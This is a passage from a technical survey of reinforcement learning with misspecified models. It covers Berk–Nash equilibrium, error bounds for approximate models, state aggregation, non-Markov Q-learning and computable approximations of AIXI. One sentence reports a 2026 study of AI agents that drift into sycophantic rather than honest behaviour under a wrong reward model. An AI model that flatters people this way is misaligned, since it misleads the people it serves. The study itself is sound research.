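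The prior and early luck decide which habit develops. Suppose the agent knows A's reward and starts with a prior equivalent to having seen B give 1 once and 0 once. It expects 1/2 from B and tries it. Since no B came before, it gets 0, lowers its estimate to 1/3 and turns to A. Its later random tries of B nearly always follow an A, so they give 0 and reinforce the low estimate. If the prior is instead equivalent to having seen B give 1 twice and 0 once, the first 0 lowers the estimate only from 2/3 to 1/2. The agent tries B again, gets 1, and usually goes on to favour B.

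Here the agent tries both actions forever, unlike the agent that never leaves the safe arm and so has no data about the other one. Its records clearly show that B is rewarded exactly when it follows another B. Bayes' rule cannot use this pattern because no candidate model allows for it.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Economists have studied such self-confirming habits for decades, since people and firms also learn with simplified models. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines a general concept for them, named after Berk and the game theorist John Nash. In a Nash equilibrium, players respond optimally to correct beliefs. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, players still respond optimally to their beliefs, but those beliefs need only fit the data that the equilibrium produces as well as the players' models allow.

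Esponda and Pouzo (2021), in *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes*, define it for a single agent whose actions affect what it observes next. The shares m(o, a) form an equilibrium if some fixed belief over the candidates meets three conditions:

1. Every action the agent takes is optimal if it plans with the average of the candidates under this belief.
2. The belief gives weight only to candidates with the smallest error K(m, ν).
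3. The shares reproduce themselves, so if observations and actions occur in these proportions now, the true environment produces observations in the same proportions at the next step.

Apart from the forced random actions, both habits in the A-and-B example satisfy these conditions. So does picking B at random 40% of the time. B then appears to be worth exactly 0.4, and the agent has no reason to prefer either action. But this third equilibrium is unstable. A few extra Bs make B look better, which leads to more Bs, and a few extra As have the opposite effect. So a learning agent will not necessarily settle into a habit just because it is an equilibrium.

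Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one equilibrium exists if there are finitely many observations and actions and the candidates form a closed and bounded family described by finitely many numbers. The proof also assumes that the candidates' probabilities vary continuously with those numbers, and that every candidate has others arbitrarily near it that give positive probability to everything that can really happen. In *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues (2023) extend the result to infinite sets of observations and actions, which many economic models need because prices and savings vary continuously.

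The link with learning takes more conditions. Suppose that a Bayesian agent plans optimally, taking into account what it may learn later, and that its shares converge. All the closest candidates must agree about what follows the pairs that keep occurring. Esponda and Pouzo prove that the limit is then a Berk–Nash equilibrium in any of these cases:

- Rewards and all the candidates' predictions depend only on the current action and its result, and not on the latest observation, as in the A-and-B example.
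- The closest candidates also agree about the pairs that do not occur.
- The agent's policy converges too, and every observation keeps occurring in a positive share of steps.

None of this guarantees that the shares converge in the first place.

If all three of these further conditions fail, an agent can settle on behaviour that is not an equilibrium, even when its model class contains the truth. Esponda and Pouzo's 2016 version gives an example. An investor thinks that two states of the market are equally likely. She can take a safe 2/3 now, or pay 1/3 for the option to choose in the next step between another safe 2/3 and a risky investment that pays 3 in one state and 0 in the other. Buying the option also reveals the state, and the risky investment offered always pays 0 in that state. A Bayesian investor foresees this and takes the safe 2/3 now. But in an equilibrium her belief is fixed.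 If it stays at one half even after the state is revealed, the risky investment looks worth 1.5, and with γ = 0.9 the option looks worth about 1.02. Esponda and Pouzo show that no fixed belief makes the safe choice optimal for an investor this patient, so the Bayesian investor's choice is not a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

Where the conditions hold, the concept explains how a learner can draw the wrong lesson from plenty of data. Esponda and Pouzo analyse an instructor who praises or criticizes students and does not know that more average performances tend to follow extreme ones. Suppose each student's successive performances are independent, and the instructor praises everything above average and criticizes everything below it. Students then improve after criticism by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and get worse after praise by the same amount. In the instructor's models, only the feedback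 can explain these changes. In equilibrium, the instructor criticizes even some performances that are above average.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the same concept to AI agents that choose between sycophantic and honest behaviour and have a wrong model of the rewards. In this analysis, how an agent ends up behaving depends partly on whether each kind of behaviour earns a reward more than half the time. These thresholds would not affect an agent with a correct model, but they considerably narrow the conditions under which an agent with a wrong one ends up behaving well.

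### Behaviour that never settles

In the A-and-B example, each habit produces data that favour it. In other cases, the data can count against whatever the agent is doing. In 1991 Yaw Nyarko described a seller whose model of demand is wrong and whose actions never converge. Esponda and Pouzo give a more general version with simple numbers.

A monopolist with no costs can charge a price of 2 or 10. It sells an average of 34 units at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10, so its average revenue is 68 or 20. It believes that average sales are a − b · price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values are a = 42 and b = 4, both outside these ranges.

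If the monopolist always charges 2, the closest model has a = 40 and b = 3. This model predicts sales at the low price perfectly, but it also predicts that the high price would sell 10 units and bring in 100. The monopolist therefore raises its price. It then sells only 2 units, and every model that fits this result predicts a revenue of more than 50 at the low price. So the monopolist returns to charging 2, and as low-price sales accumulate, the high price begins to seem more profitable again.

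The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the monopolist charges 10 one time in 36. The closest model then has a = 40 and b = 10/3, and it predicts a revenue of 66⅔ at either price. Both predictions are wrong, since the true average revenue is 20 at a price of 10 and 68 at the other price. But the monopolist's forecast of its overall average revenue is correct, because 35/36 · 68 + 1/36 · 20 = 66⅔.

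If the monopolist charges 10 more often than in equilibrium, the low price is best under the closest model, and if it charges 10 less often, the high price is best. The price keeps changing, but this feedback pushes the proportions towards the equilibrium. Esponda and colleagues prove that the proportions converge in some of Nyarko's examples, and they give other cases where the proportions never settle.

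The monopolist loses only 2% of the best possible revenue, whereas the agent that favours A loses more than half of what it could earn. Berk's result correctly describes the posterior in both cases. The size of the loss depends on how the closest models rank the actions, which the error K does not measure.

### When an approximately right model is enough

A planner can do well with a wrong model ν if, after every history and action, ν's distribution over the next percept is within a small enough δ of the true one in total variation, meaning that no event's probability is off by more than δ.

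First compare the value of one policy π in the model and in the true environment. Let Δ be the largest gap between V^π_ν(h) and V^π_μ(h) over all histories. By the Bellman equation, each value is an average of (1 − γ)r + γV over the next percept. The two averages can differ because the percept probabilities differ, which changes the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 by at most δ. They can also differ because the values one step later differ, which adds at most γΔ. Therefore

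Δ ≤ δ + γΔ, so Δ ≤ δ/(1 − γ)

Now let π̂ be an optimal policy in the model and π∗ an optimal policy in the true environment. Moving from the true environment to the model lowers the value of π∗ by at most δ/(1 − γ). In the model, π̂ is at least as good as π∗. Moving back to the true environment lowers the value of π̂ by at most δ/(1 − γ) again. Planning with the wrong model therefore costs at most

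V∗_μ(h) − V^π̂_μ(h) ≤ 2δ/(1 − γ)

With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.2, a fifth of the range of values. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.01, δ would have to be 0.00005. When γ is close to 1, δ must be this small because a small error recurs at every step of a long horizon.

The bound is not overly cautious. Suppose the agent must commit to one of two jobs. The first gives a reward of 0.911 per step, with a 0.001 risk per step of ending all reward. The second gives a reward of 1 per step with no such risk. The model swaps the two risks. Under the model, the first job is worth 0.911 and the second about 0.910, so the agent takes the first. The true values are about 0.829 and 1, so an error of 0.001 in the per-step risks loses the agent about 0.17 in value.

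*Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes this kind of uniform accuracy for planning in an MDP, with a single bound on the error across all state-action pairs. It notes that the bound can be estimated if the model is built from independent samples of the true transitions. If the model is an inaccurate simulator, the bound is generally unknown.

Low average error on the agent's own data is a much weaker condition. In the A-and-B example, the closest model for the agent that favours A has a total variation error of 0 for action A, 0.05 for a B after an A, and 0.95 for a B after a B. Because the last two cases are rare, the average is only 0.00475 per step. Putting this average into the bound with γ = 0.9 would give a loss of at most 0.095, but the real loss is 0.45, even compared with an agent that favours B and explores just as much. With a tenth of the exploration,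 the average error would fall to about 0.00005, and the loss would be even larger. The bound has to use the largest error, 0.95, which makes the bound useless here.

Small errors at each step can grow into large ones when they are measured as distances. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a result in which one-step errors compound geometrically, at a rate set by how much the learned model stretches small differences. If a model misplaces a robot by a millimetre at each step and stretches earlier differences by 10% per step, the error can exceed a metre after 50 steps. Total variation avoids this kind of growth because it is a far stricter measure. If the predicted and true positions are both certain but differ by even a millimetre, the error is already at its maximum.

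### Knowing that a good model exists

The bound applies to a model the agent already has. Knowing only that some member of a class is approximately right is much less useful. For example, the combination lock with thirty binary moves has about a billion codes, and we can treat each code as a single choice worth 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. We can assign each code a unit vector with 8,400 entries. With vectors this long, we can choose them so that the dot product of any two different codes' vectors is between −0.1 and 0.1.

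A linear model predicts the worth of a code by multiplying its list by a list of weights in this way. If the weights are the right code's own list, the model predicts 1 for that code and a number within 0.1 of 0 for every other. So whichever code is right, some linear model with 8,400 parameters is accurate to within 0.1 everywhere. But knowing this doesn't rule out any codes, and each failed attempt rules out only one, so the agent still needs about half a billion attempts on average. If some linear model were exactly right, and the lists were varied enough, the agent could work out the model's weights from 8,400 well-chosen attempts.

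Simon Du, Sham Kakade and colleagues proved in 2019 that the same obstacle arises in sequential problems. Even if a linear function of known features approximates the value of every action well, the number of trials an agent needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Such results show that a small error in the class does not by itself mean an agent needs only slightly more data, though learning may still be feasible with some approximately correct classes.

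Recent work therefore states the form of the error explicitly. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) studies agents that are penalized for departing from a reference policy. It proves regret bounds with a separate term for misspecification, and stresses that the possible guarantees depend critically on how misspecification is defined. More data cannot make the model class more accurate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that bounds that assume realizability become vacuous when it fails, and that the algorithms may then produce bad policies "without warning". The agent that favours A is an example, since its average reward is exactly what it expects.

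### Changing the update, the data or the goal

One group of repairs makes Bayesian updating more cautious. Instead of multiplying a candidate's prior weight by the probability it gave to the data, one multiplies it by that probability raised to a power η between 0 and 1:

w_η(ν | h) ∝ w(ν) · ν(percepts | actions)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and smaller values make every observation count for less. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen studied this approach in a 2017 paper on linear regression. In their simulations, all data points were equally noisy under every model, but about half of the actual points had no noise. Ordinary Bayesian updating put too much weight on complicated curves and predicted poorly, even though the correct curve was among the candidates. Their method, SafeBayes, uses the data to choose the η at which single candidates drawn from the posterior would have predicted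 each new point best, which restored good predictions.

In the fair coin example, a lower η can help. After an excess of 100 heads, an ordinary Bayesian with the candidates 1/4 and 3/4 predicts heads with probability 0.75. With η = 0.01, the odds between the candidates are only 3 to 1, and the mixture predicts 0.625, which is closer to the true probability of 0.5. But any fixed η only delays the swings, because the excess keeps growing as the tosses continue.

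Cautious updating doesn't help the agent that favours A. Raising all the probabilities to the same power makes the posterior change more slowly, but the closest model is still the one with b = 0.05. The agent's inference from its data is already as good as its models allow, so a repair has to change either the data or the measure of fit.

In 2012, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proposed a way to collect data for learning a model when the true one may not be in the model class. Fitting a model once to exploratory data is risky, because the policy that looks best in the model may lead to situations the data did not cover. In each round of their method, half of the new data come from a fixed exploration scheme and half from the current policy. The learner then fits a model to all the data so far and plans again. They proved that this yields a near-optimal policy if some model in the class has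 a low error on the combined data and the exploration scheme covers the situations that a good policy would reach. They also tested the method on simulated helicopter manoeuvres.

In the A-and-B example, suppose the exploration scheme picks each action half the time. B then pays in half of the exploratory tries. When these data are combined with an equal amount from the agent that favours A, B appears to pay with probability (0.25 + 0.0025)/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.46. This is above A's 0.4, so the agent switches to B, and its new data raise the estimate to about 0.8. But if A paid 0.5, the estimate of 0.46 would be too low and the agent would stay with A, although favouring B would still earn far more. Random choices rarely produce the long runs of B that a good policy would. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee is weak in either case, because every model in the class has a substantial error on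 data that contain many Bs.

Another repair is to change the objective used to fit the model, because models that fit the data well do not always lead to good policies. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Nathan Lambert and colleagues found in 2020 that the correlation between a model's likelihood and the reward of the resulting policy was as low as 0.07 on a simulated running robot. They could also alter a model so that its likelihood stayed the same but the reward halved.

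*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes fitting models by how well they predict the values of policies, with the worst prediction counting most. In its example, a television in the background shows random noise, while everything relevant to the reward is deterministic. The models are deterministic and have limited capacity. A model that maximizes likelihood may use that capacity on the noise and get the relevant part wrong. A model fitted to policy values can ignore the television and predict every policy's value correctly, even though its relative entropy from the truth is high.

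The same idea works on the A-and-B models if we choose a single b to predict the long-run average rewards of both habits. The model predicts 0.38 + 0.05b for favouring A and 0.02 + 0.95b for favouring B, and the true averages are 0.3825 and 0.9225. The larger of the two errors is smallest at b = 0.905, where both are about 0.043, and favouring B is optimal in this model. But calculating this b requires knowing what the agent would earn if it favoured B, and an agent that favours A has almost no data about that. The model also still mispredicts every individual reward from B, because a model can predict those correctly only if its state includes the previous action.

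## Compressing histories into a small set of states

An agent whose state includes its last action has no trouble with the A-and-B example. More generally, an agent can look for a short summary of the history that keeps what matters for its decisions, and use the standard methods for small Markov decision processes on that summary. In *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, Hutter (2009) described finding such summaries as an art that takes designers significant effort, and set out to automate it.

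### From histories to a small decision process

A map φ assigns each history h to one of finitely many states, s = φ(h). The textbook map uses the latest observation as the state, and the usual Atari map uses the latest four frames. In the light game, a good map keeps the colour in the state until the agent has pressed a button.

After history h and action a, the next state is s′ and the reward is r with some probability μ_φ(s′, r | h, a). This is the total probability of all the percepts that contain r and lead to s′, and it may still depend on the whole history. In *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, Hutter turns it into a process on the states alone by averaging over the histories in each state:

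p(s′, r | s, a) = Σ_{h : φ(h) = s} B(h | s, a) · μ_φ(s′, r | h, a)

The weights B(h | s, a) cover histories of every length and sum to 1 for each state and action. They may differ between actions. The resulting p, called the surrogate process, is an MDP by construction.

An agent that does not know μ can estimate p by dividing the number of times s′ and r followed action a in state s by the number of times it took a in s. Its own behaviour then determines the weights. Hutter shows that the estimates approach p if the pair (s, a) keeps occurring in a positive share of steps and the frequencies obey a law of large numbers, as they do in many processes without the Markov property. The agent then finds the best policy for p, and after each history h it takes the action this policy prescribes for φ(h).

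### What histories in one state must share

Whether this policy is any good in the real environment depends on what the histories in a state have in common.

| Histories in one state share | If they agree exactly | If they agree approximately |
|---|---|---|
| the probabilities of the next state and reward (Markov) | optimal | nearly optimal |
| the optimal value of every action | optimal | nearly optimal |
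| the optimal value and the best action | optimal | can be bad |
| only the optimal value, or only the best action | can be bad | can be bad |

Each of the first three conditions implies the one below it. Under the first, the weights make no difference, and the small process has the same optimal values as the real environment. The second is much weaker because the state no longer has to predict what comes next. Under the third, the values of inferior actions may also vary within a state.

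In the light game, the optimal value alone is not enough because it is the same after either colour, while the best button depends on the colour.

Merging histories that share only their best action can also fail, as an example from Hutter shows. An agent that cares only about the next reward can be in one of two situations. In the first, action α gives 1/6 and β gives 0. In the second, α gives 1 and β gives 1/2. So α is better in both, but it always leads to the first situation, while β leads to each with probability 1/2. Suppose a map merges the two situations and the agent takes each action many times in a row. It then records an average reward of 1/6 for α and 1/4 for β, and wrongly concludes that β is better.

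Hutter left open whether approximate agreement is enough under the third condition. Majeed and Hutter (2021) report in *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* that Jan Leike soon found a counterexample. A simple case shows how the policy can go wrong. Suppose an agent again cares only about the next reward, and a state contains two kinds of history. After the first kind, the first action gives 0.50 and the second gives 0. After the second kind, the first action gives 0.51 and the second gives 0.505. The first action is always best, and the optimal values differ by only 0.01. But if the agent has taken the first action only after the first kind of history and the second action only after the second kind, the actions' values in the small process are 0.50 and 0.505. The second action is therefore optimal in the small process, but taking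 it after the first kind of history loses 0.5. Making the optimal values agree more closely would not reduce this loss.

Majeed and Hutter fix the condition by also requiring histories in the same state to have the same nearly optimal actions. In the example, the second action is nearly optimal after only one kind of history, so the corrected map assigns the two kinds to different states.

A map can also merge actions. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) extends the guarantees for the first two conditions to such maps. If the map preserves only optimal values, there is in general no near-optimal deterministic policy that uses the merged states and actions.

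### A door that opens on even steps

An agent with discount factor γ = 0.5 is either inside or outside a room, and at each step it can try the door or wait. From outside, the door opens only on even-numbered steps, but the agent gets a small reward for trying it on odd-numbered steps. Because γ = 0.5, the value of an action is the average of the reward and the optimal value one step later.

| State and action | Reward | Next state | Optimal value of the action |
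|---|---|---|---|
| outside, try the door, odd step | 0.4 | outside | (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4 |
| outside, try the door, even step | 0 | inside | (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4 |
| outside, wait | 0 | outside | (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.2 |
| inside, wait | 0.8 | inside | (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8 |
| inside, try the door | 0 | outside | (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.2 |

Suppose the map keeps only whether the agent is inside or outside. The resulting process is not Markov, because the step number determines whether trying the door from outside gets the agent inside. But the optimal value of trying the door is 0.4 in both cases, so the second condition holds.

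If a share q of the agent's tries fell on even steps, the small process gives each try a probability q of success and an average reward of 0.4(1 − q). The value of trying is then

½ · 0.4(1 − q) + ½ · [0.8q + 0.4(1 − q)] = 0.4

for every q. The agent therefore learns to try the door when outside and wait when inside, which is optimal. With q = ½, its model of the door has an error of 0.69 nats on every try, and no amount of data reduces this error. It costs the agent nothing, because the model is wrong only about something that does not affect the values.

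### How errors in the action values add up

Exact agreement is rare, so Hutter also proves a bound for maps under which the optimal values of an action differ by at most ε within a state. The proof has three steps:

1. Let δ be the largest gap between an action's optimal value in the small process and its optimal value after a real history. Errors about the next state contribute at most γδ to this gap, and averaging over the histories in a state adds at most ε. So δ ≤ γδ + ε, which gives δ ≤ ε/(1 − γ).
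2. The small process may overrate the action it recommends by δ and underrate the best one by δ. The recommended action is therefore within 2ε/(1 − γ) of the best.
3. The agent may make such an error at every step, which contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

The policy π̃ from the small process therefore satisfies, after every history,

V∗_μ(h) − V^π̃_μ(h) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)²

For γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 200 times ε, and for γ = 0.99 it is at most 20,000 times ε. The bound does not depend on the weights B, so it holds however the agent gathered its data.

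### One number of states for every environment

The bound has a surprising consequence. Values lie between 0 and 1, so one can divide that range into small intervals and put two histories in the same state if, for every action, their optimal values fall in the same interval. To keep the loss below a chosen accuracy ε, the intervals must have width ε(1 − γ)²/2. With A actions, the number of states is then at most

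(2 / (ε(1 − γ)²))^A

Majeed and Hutter state Hutter's result in this form, with a slightly better constant. The result holds for every environment, however complex, including incomputable ones.

For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, there are 2 million intervals per action, so two actions need at most 4 · 10¹² states. That is about the number of histories of length 14 with two actions and four percepts, but the bound on states stays the same as histories get longer and more numerous. If ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 are good enough, 4 million states suffice.

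The number of states grows exponentially with the number of actions. *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed and Hutter, 2020) avoids this by splitting each action into binary choices. An agent with 1,024 actions makes ten choices in a row. After each of the first nine, it sees the old observation again and receives a reward of 0. After the tenth, the environment receives the complete action and responds. The discount factor per choice is the tenth root of γ, so ten choices discount the future as much as one action did before. Majeed and Hutter prove that an optimal policy for the split version is also optimal in the original. Each state then records only two action values instead of 1,024.

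Their 2021 map needs fewer states because it records one value, the best action and a yes or no for each other action. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bounds are approximately:

| What the map records | 2 actions | 1,024 actions |
|---|---|---|
| the optimal value of every action | 4 · 10¹² | 10⁶⁴⁵² |
| the same, with binary choices | 4 · 10¹² | 4 · 10¹⁸ |
| the optimal value, the best action and the nearly optimal actions | 1.6 · 10⁷ | 4 · 10³¹⁷ |
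| the same, with binary choices | 1.7 · 10⁷ | 1.6 · 10¹⁰ |

Majeed and Hutter concede that their 2020 bound is still huge for any reasonable accuracy and discount factor. Even the smallest figure for 1,024 actions is too large for an agent that must visit every state many times. But these are upper bounds, and a particular environment may need far fewer states, as in the door example, which needs two.

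### Q-learning without the Markov property

Q-learning estimates the action values directly, without building the small process. After each step, it moves its estimate q(s, a) part of the way towards (1 − γ)r + γ · max q(s′, ·), where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over its actions. The classical proofs that the estimates converge to the optimal values assume a Markov process. *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes* (Majeed and Hutter, 2018) replaces that assumption with the second condition above, that histories mapped to the same state have exactly the same optimal action values. The proof also requires bounded rewards, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and a process in which the agent can reach every state from every other under any policy.

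In the door example, the estimate for trying the door moves towards one target on odd steps and another on even steps, but both targets equal 0.4 once the other estimates are right. In the general proof, each history likewise defines its own update. On average, every update brings the estimates closer to the same optimal values by at least a fixed factor, so the order in which the histories occur does not matter.

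Majeed and Hutter tested this in simulation. In their second task, the probability that the environment accepts a correct key depends on the share of keys it has accepted so far. The process therefore depends on the whole history, and no finite set of hidden states describes it. The rewards offset these changes in probability, and Q-learning found the right values.

They call the second condition necessary as well as sufficient, which is correct for convergence to the optimal values, because a table with one entry per state cannot store two different values for the same state. But Q-learning can also converge to other values. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) proves convergence to a limit for a broad class of ergodic processes that are not Markov. Convergence alone is therefore little evidence of a good policy. In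 the light game, for example, the estimates of a memoryless agent that presses buttons at random converge to ½ for both buttons, which is wrong after every history.

Most practical algorithms for partially observable problems either cut the history to a fixed window or compress it with a recurrent network (Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2023, *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning*). Neither method generally produces a Markov state.

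### The regret of an agent with a simple state

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) studies how quickly such an agent learns. The agent updates a small internal state from its last state, action and observation, and runs a version of Q-learning that starts with high value estimates and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The agent raises its discount factor towards 1 as it gathers data.

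The distortion Δ measures the quality of the state. It is the largest difference between the optimal values of the same action after two histories that share a state. Here values are total discounted rewards, without the factor 1 − γ, and Δ covers all planning horizons above a certain length. In the long run, the agent's average reward per step is at most 4Δ below the best that any policy could achieve. No algorithm could do much better in general, because in some environments even the best policy that uses only the state loses Δ per step.

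On the same scale, Hutter's bound is 2Δ/(1 − γ). With Δ = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, it allows a loss of 1, which is the whole range of values, while the bound of Dong and colleagues allows 0.02. However, Hutter's bound covers every history and any way of gathering data, while theirs covers the long-run average of one particular algorithm.

If Δ is 0, the regret after T steps grows roughly as

(√(S·A) + τ) · T^(4/5)

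where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and τ is the averaging time of the best policy that uses only the state. The full bound has further terms that matter less as T grows. The complexity of the environment does not appear in it. The average regret falls slowly, by a factor of about four when T grows from a million to a billion.

The result assumes a finite averaging time τ, which requires the policy's average reward over T steps to be within τ/T of its long-run average from every possible history. If some history ends in a trap with reward 0 forever, no policy with a positive long-run average meets this condition. The result therefore applies to environments of any complexity, except those where a single mistake can permanently ruin a good policy's rewards.

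In an example from Dong and colleagues, an agent runs a service station, and its state records only whether a customer is present. Each customer pays 1 dollar on arrival, and fast service costs 50 cents per step. New customers arrive less often if any of the last dozen waited long, so fast service pays off only if the agent keeps it up. Two simpler agents, one of which tested small increases in the share of fast service, never abandoned slow service. The optimistic agent eventually learned that fast service brings in more customers, even though its state doesn't record past waiting times.

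### Finding the map

So far the agent has been given its map. Hutter acknowledges that his universal map depends on the optimal action values, and that an agent that knew these would not need a map. The bound is useful only if the agent can search a set of candidate maps and recognize a good one.

It is hard to tell whether a map is good because a bad map cannot be detected from its own small process alone. The optimal values of that process satisfy its Bellman equation exactly, even if the map puts every history in a single state. In the light game, the memoryless agent expects ½ and earns ½ on average. It discovers the problem only by comparing its map with one that retains the colour, for which the expected reward is 1.

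Feature reinforcement learning, which Hutter began in 2009, scores each map from histories to states by how close the resulting state process is to Markov, with a penalty for complex maps. In the door example, the process becomes Markov if the map also records whether the step number is even. The score may therefore favour this map, even though it has twice as many states and earns no extra reward. By 2014 Hutter considered the Markov requirement too restrictive.

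Hutter suggested comparing the solutions of the small decision processes that different maps produce. If merging some states leaves the optimal action values and the policy unchanged, the agent should prefer the coarser map. When neither of two maps refines the other, the agent can combine them into one finer map and compare each with the finer map. With unlimited data and at least one exact map among the candidates, an exhaustive search finds an exact map with the fewest states. But real agents have limited data, so they need a test for approximate equality, a suitable penalty for complexity, enough exploration and a faster search. Hutter had no algorithm that combined these with a performance guarantee.

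*Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2013) scores maps more directly. It sums the squared errors of the Q-learning updates along the observed history, adds a penalty on the number of parameters, and minimizes the total over both maps and values. In the light game, the memoryless map leaves a squared error of ¼ at each button press, and the map that remembers the colour leaves none. The two-state map in the door example also leaves no error, so it is acceptable under this score even though it is not Markov. The score is harder to interpret in random environments, because even a perfect map leaves errors when chance affects the rewards.

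Some algorithms for choosing among maps have guarantees if one of the maps is Markov. Odalric-Ambrym Maillard and colleagues gave the first in 2011, and Phuong Nguyen and colleagues extended it in 2013 to infinitely many candidate maps, with regret of order m^(2/3) after m steps. A later algorithm from the same group reduced this to order m^(1/2). Ignoring constants, the regret after a million steps would be 10,000 for the first rate and 1,000 for the second. The analysis generally requires that the agent can get from any state of the MDP that the Markov map produces to any other within a limited time.

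Hutter believed that much of this analysis would still hold if the correct map preserved only action values. But the proofs rely on repeated visits to a Markov state giving independent samples, and they concern average reward, whereas Hutter's own theorems concern discounted reward. Dong and colleagues don't need the Markov property, but they fix the map in advance.

Assuming that a correct map is among the candidates is the realizability assumption applied to maps instead of environments. It is weaker in one respect, because many different environments can share a map and Hutter's bound guarantees that every environment has a good map of limited size. Majeed and Hutter similarly argue that a set of candidates based on action values can be much smaller than one that must contain a true Markov model.

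But a map with few states can contain most of the solution. For the thirty-move combination lock, about 60 states are enough if they record how many moves the agent has made and whether all of them were right. The map can compute that state only if the code is built into it. Each code therefore needs its own map, and finding the right map is as hard as finding the code. A map that records all the moves so far works for every code, but it has about a billion states.

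## Agents that can be computed

AIXI's mixture already contains every computable hypothesis about the whole history, so AIXI does not have to search for a good map. But no computer can run AIXI, so a working agent has to leave out part of the mixture, part of the planning, or both.

### Answers that never settle

A function is computable if some program always stops with the right answer. Limit computability is a weaker property. It requires only a program that revises its answer finitely many times before settling on the right one, and there may be no way to tell which revision is the last. The predictions of Solomonoff's prior are limit computable because running more programs for longer gives estimates that converge to them.

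Leike proved that AIXI's actions are not asymptotically computable, although Hutter had called AIXI "only asymptotically computable" in 2003. The difficulty is in comparing actions. Suppose the estimated values of a red and a green button both approach 0.5. The two estimates may alternate forever in which is higher, so a program that always picks the button with the higher estimate never settles on one. Either button will do if the values are equal, but the program can't distinguish a tie from a small difference that has not shown up yet. The agents built with reflective oracles avoid this problem because their oracle may break exact ties at random.

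Leike also proved that ε-optimal versions of AIXI, whose value is within ε of the optimum, are limit computable. A program can find a nearly best action by keeping its current choice until another action's estimated value is higher by some margin, such as 0.005. Once all the estimates are within 0.001 of their final values, the program only switches to actions that are better by more than 0.003. Values cannot exceed 1, so the switching stops, and the final choice is within 0.007 of the best. Small losses at later steps add up, so an agent that must stay within ε over its whole future needs a smaller margin. These agents are still impractical, because nobody knows how long to wait before acting on the program's answer.

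A computable agent has to give up some guarantees, and prediction alone shows why. For any computable predictor, a program only slightly longer than the predictor's own can generate a sequence by always choosing the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor therefore fails on a computable sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a second predictor that predicts this sequence confidently takes about as long to run as the first. Adding the second predictor to the mixture gives a new predictor, which fails on a new sequence. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports a stronger conclusion by Tom Sterkenburg, that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's predictor. The guarantees can still hold for a smaller class.

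### AIXItl

Hutter's own computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps to choose an action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward its policy will earn. AIXItl takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. To exclude overestimates, it admits only programs for which it has found a proof, up to a chosen length, that their estimates never exceed their policies' true values in AIXI's mixture. It searches for proofs once, at the start, which requires a formal logic and a definition of the universal machine within that logic.

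There are about 2^l programs to run, so each action takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. If l is 100 bits (about a dozen typed characters) and t is a million, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would take about 40 billion years per action.

AIXItl does at least as well, in Hutter's ordering, as every program within its time limit t and length limit l whose claims about its own value can be proved. A program that acts well but can't prove much about its own value has little influence on which action AIXItl chooses. AIXItl's actions do not converge to AIXI's as t and l grow. Each AIXItl is computable, so convergence would make AIXI limit computable, which Leike's theorem rules out.

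### Averaging over context trees

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes a more practical agent, MC-AIXI-CTW. It replaces AIXI's mixture over programs with a mixture over context trees, and exact planning with random search.

The agent writes its history as a string of bits and predicts the next percept bit by bit. A context tree determines how many of the latest bits matter for a prediction. In one example, if the latest bit is 1, the tree looks no further. If it is 0, the tree also looks at the bit before. Each of the three resulting contexts is a leaf of the tree, with its own probability that the next bit is 1. A leaf that has seen a zeros and b ones estimates this probability as

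(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

The prior favours small trees by giving each tree the weight 2^(−c), where c is the number of its nodes, not counting leaves at the maximum depth D. The example tree has five nodes, so its weight is 1/32 if D = 3. If D = 2, two of its leaves are at the maximum depth and its weight is 1/8.

There are 26 trees of depth at most 3, and about 10¹⁸¹ of depth at most 10. Context-tree weighting, which Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, averages over all of them without listing them. For each node n, let KT(n) be the probability that the estimator above gives to all the bits seen in that context. The weighted probability P(n) of those bits is KT(n) at the maximum depth, and otherwise

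P(n) = ½ · KT(n) + ½ · P(n0) · P(n1)

where n0 and n1 are the two longer contexts below n. The first term covers the trees that stop at n, and the second covers all those that continue. A tree that continues can combine any subtree on one side with any subtree on the other, so the sum over all pairs is a product of two sums. The value at the root is the prediction of the whole mixture. A new bit changes the counts only along one path from the root to the maximum depth, so an update takes about D operations.

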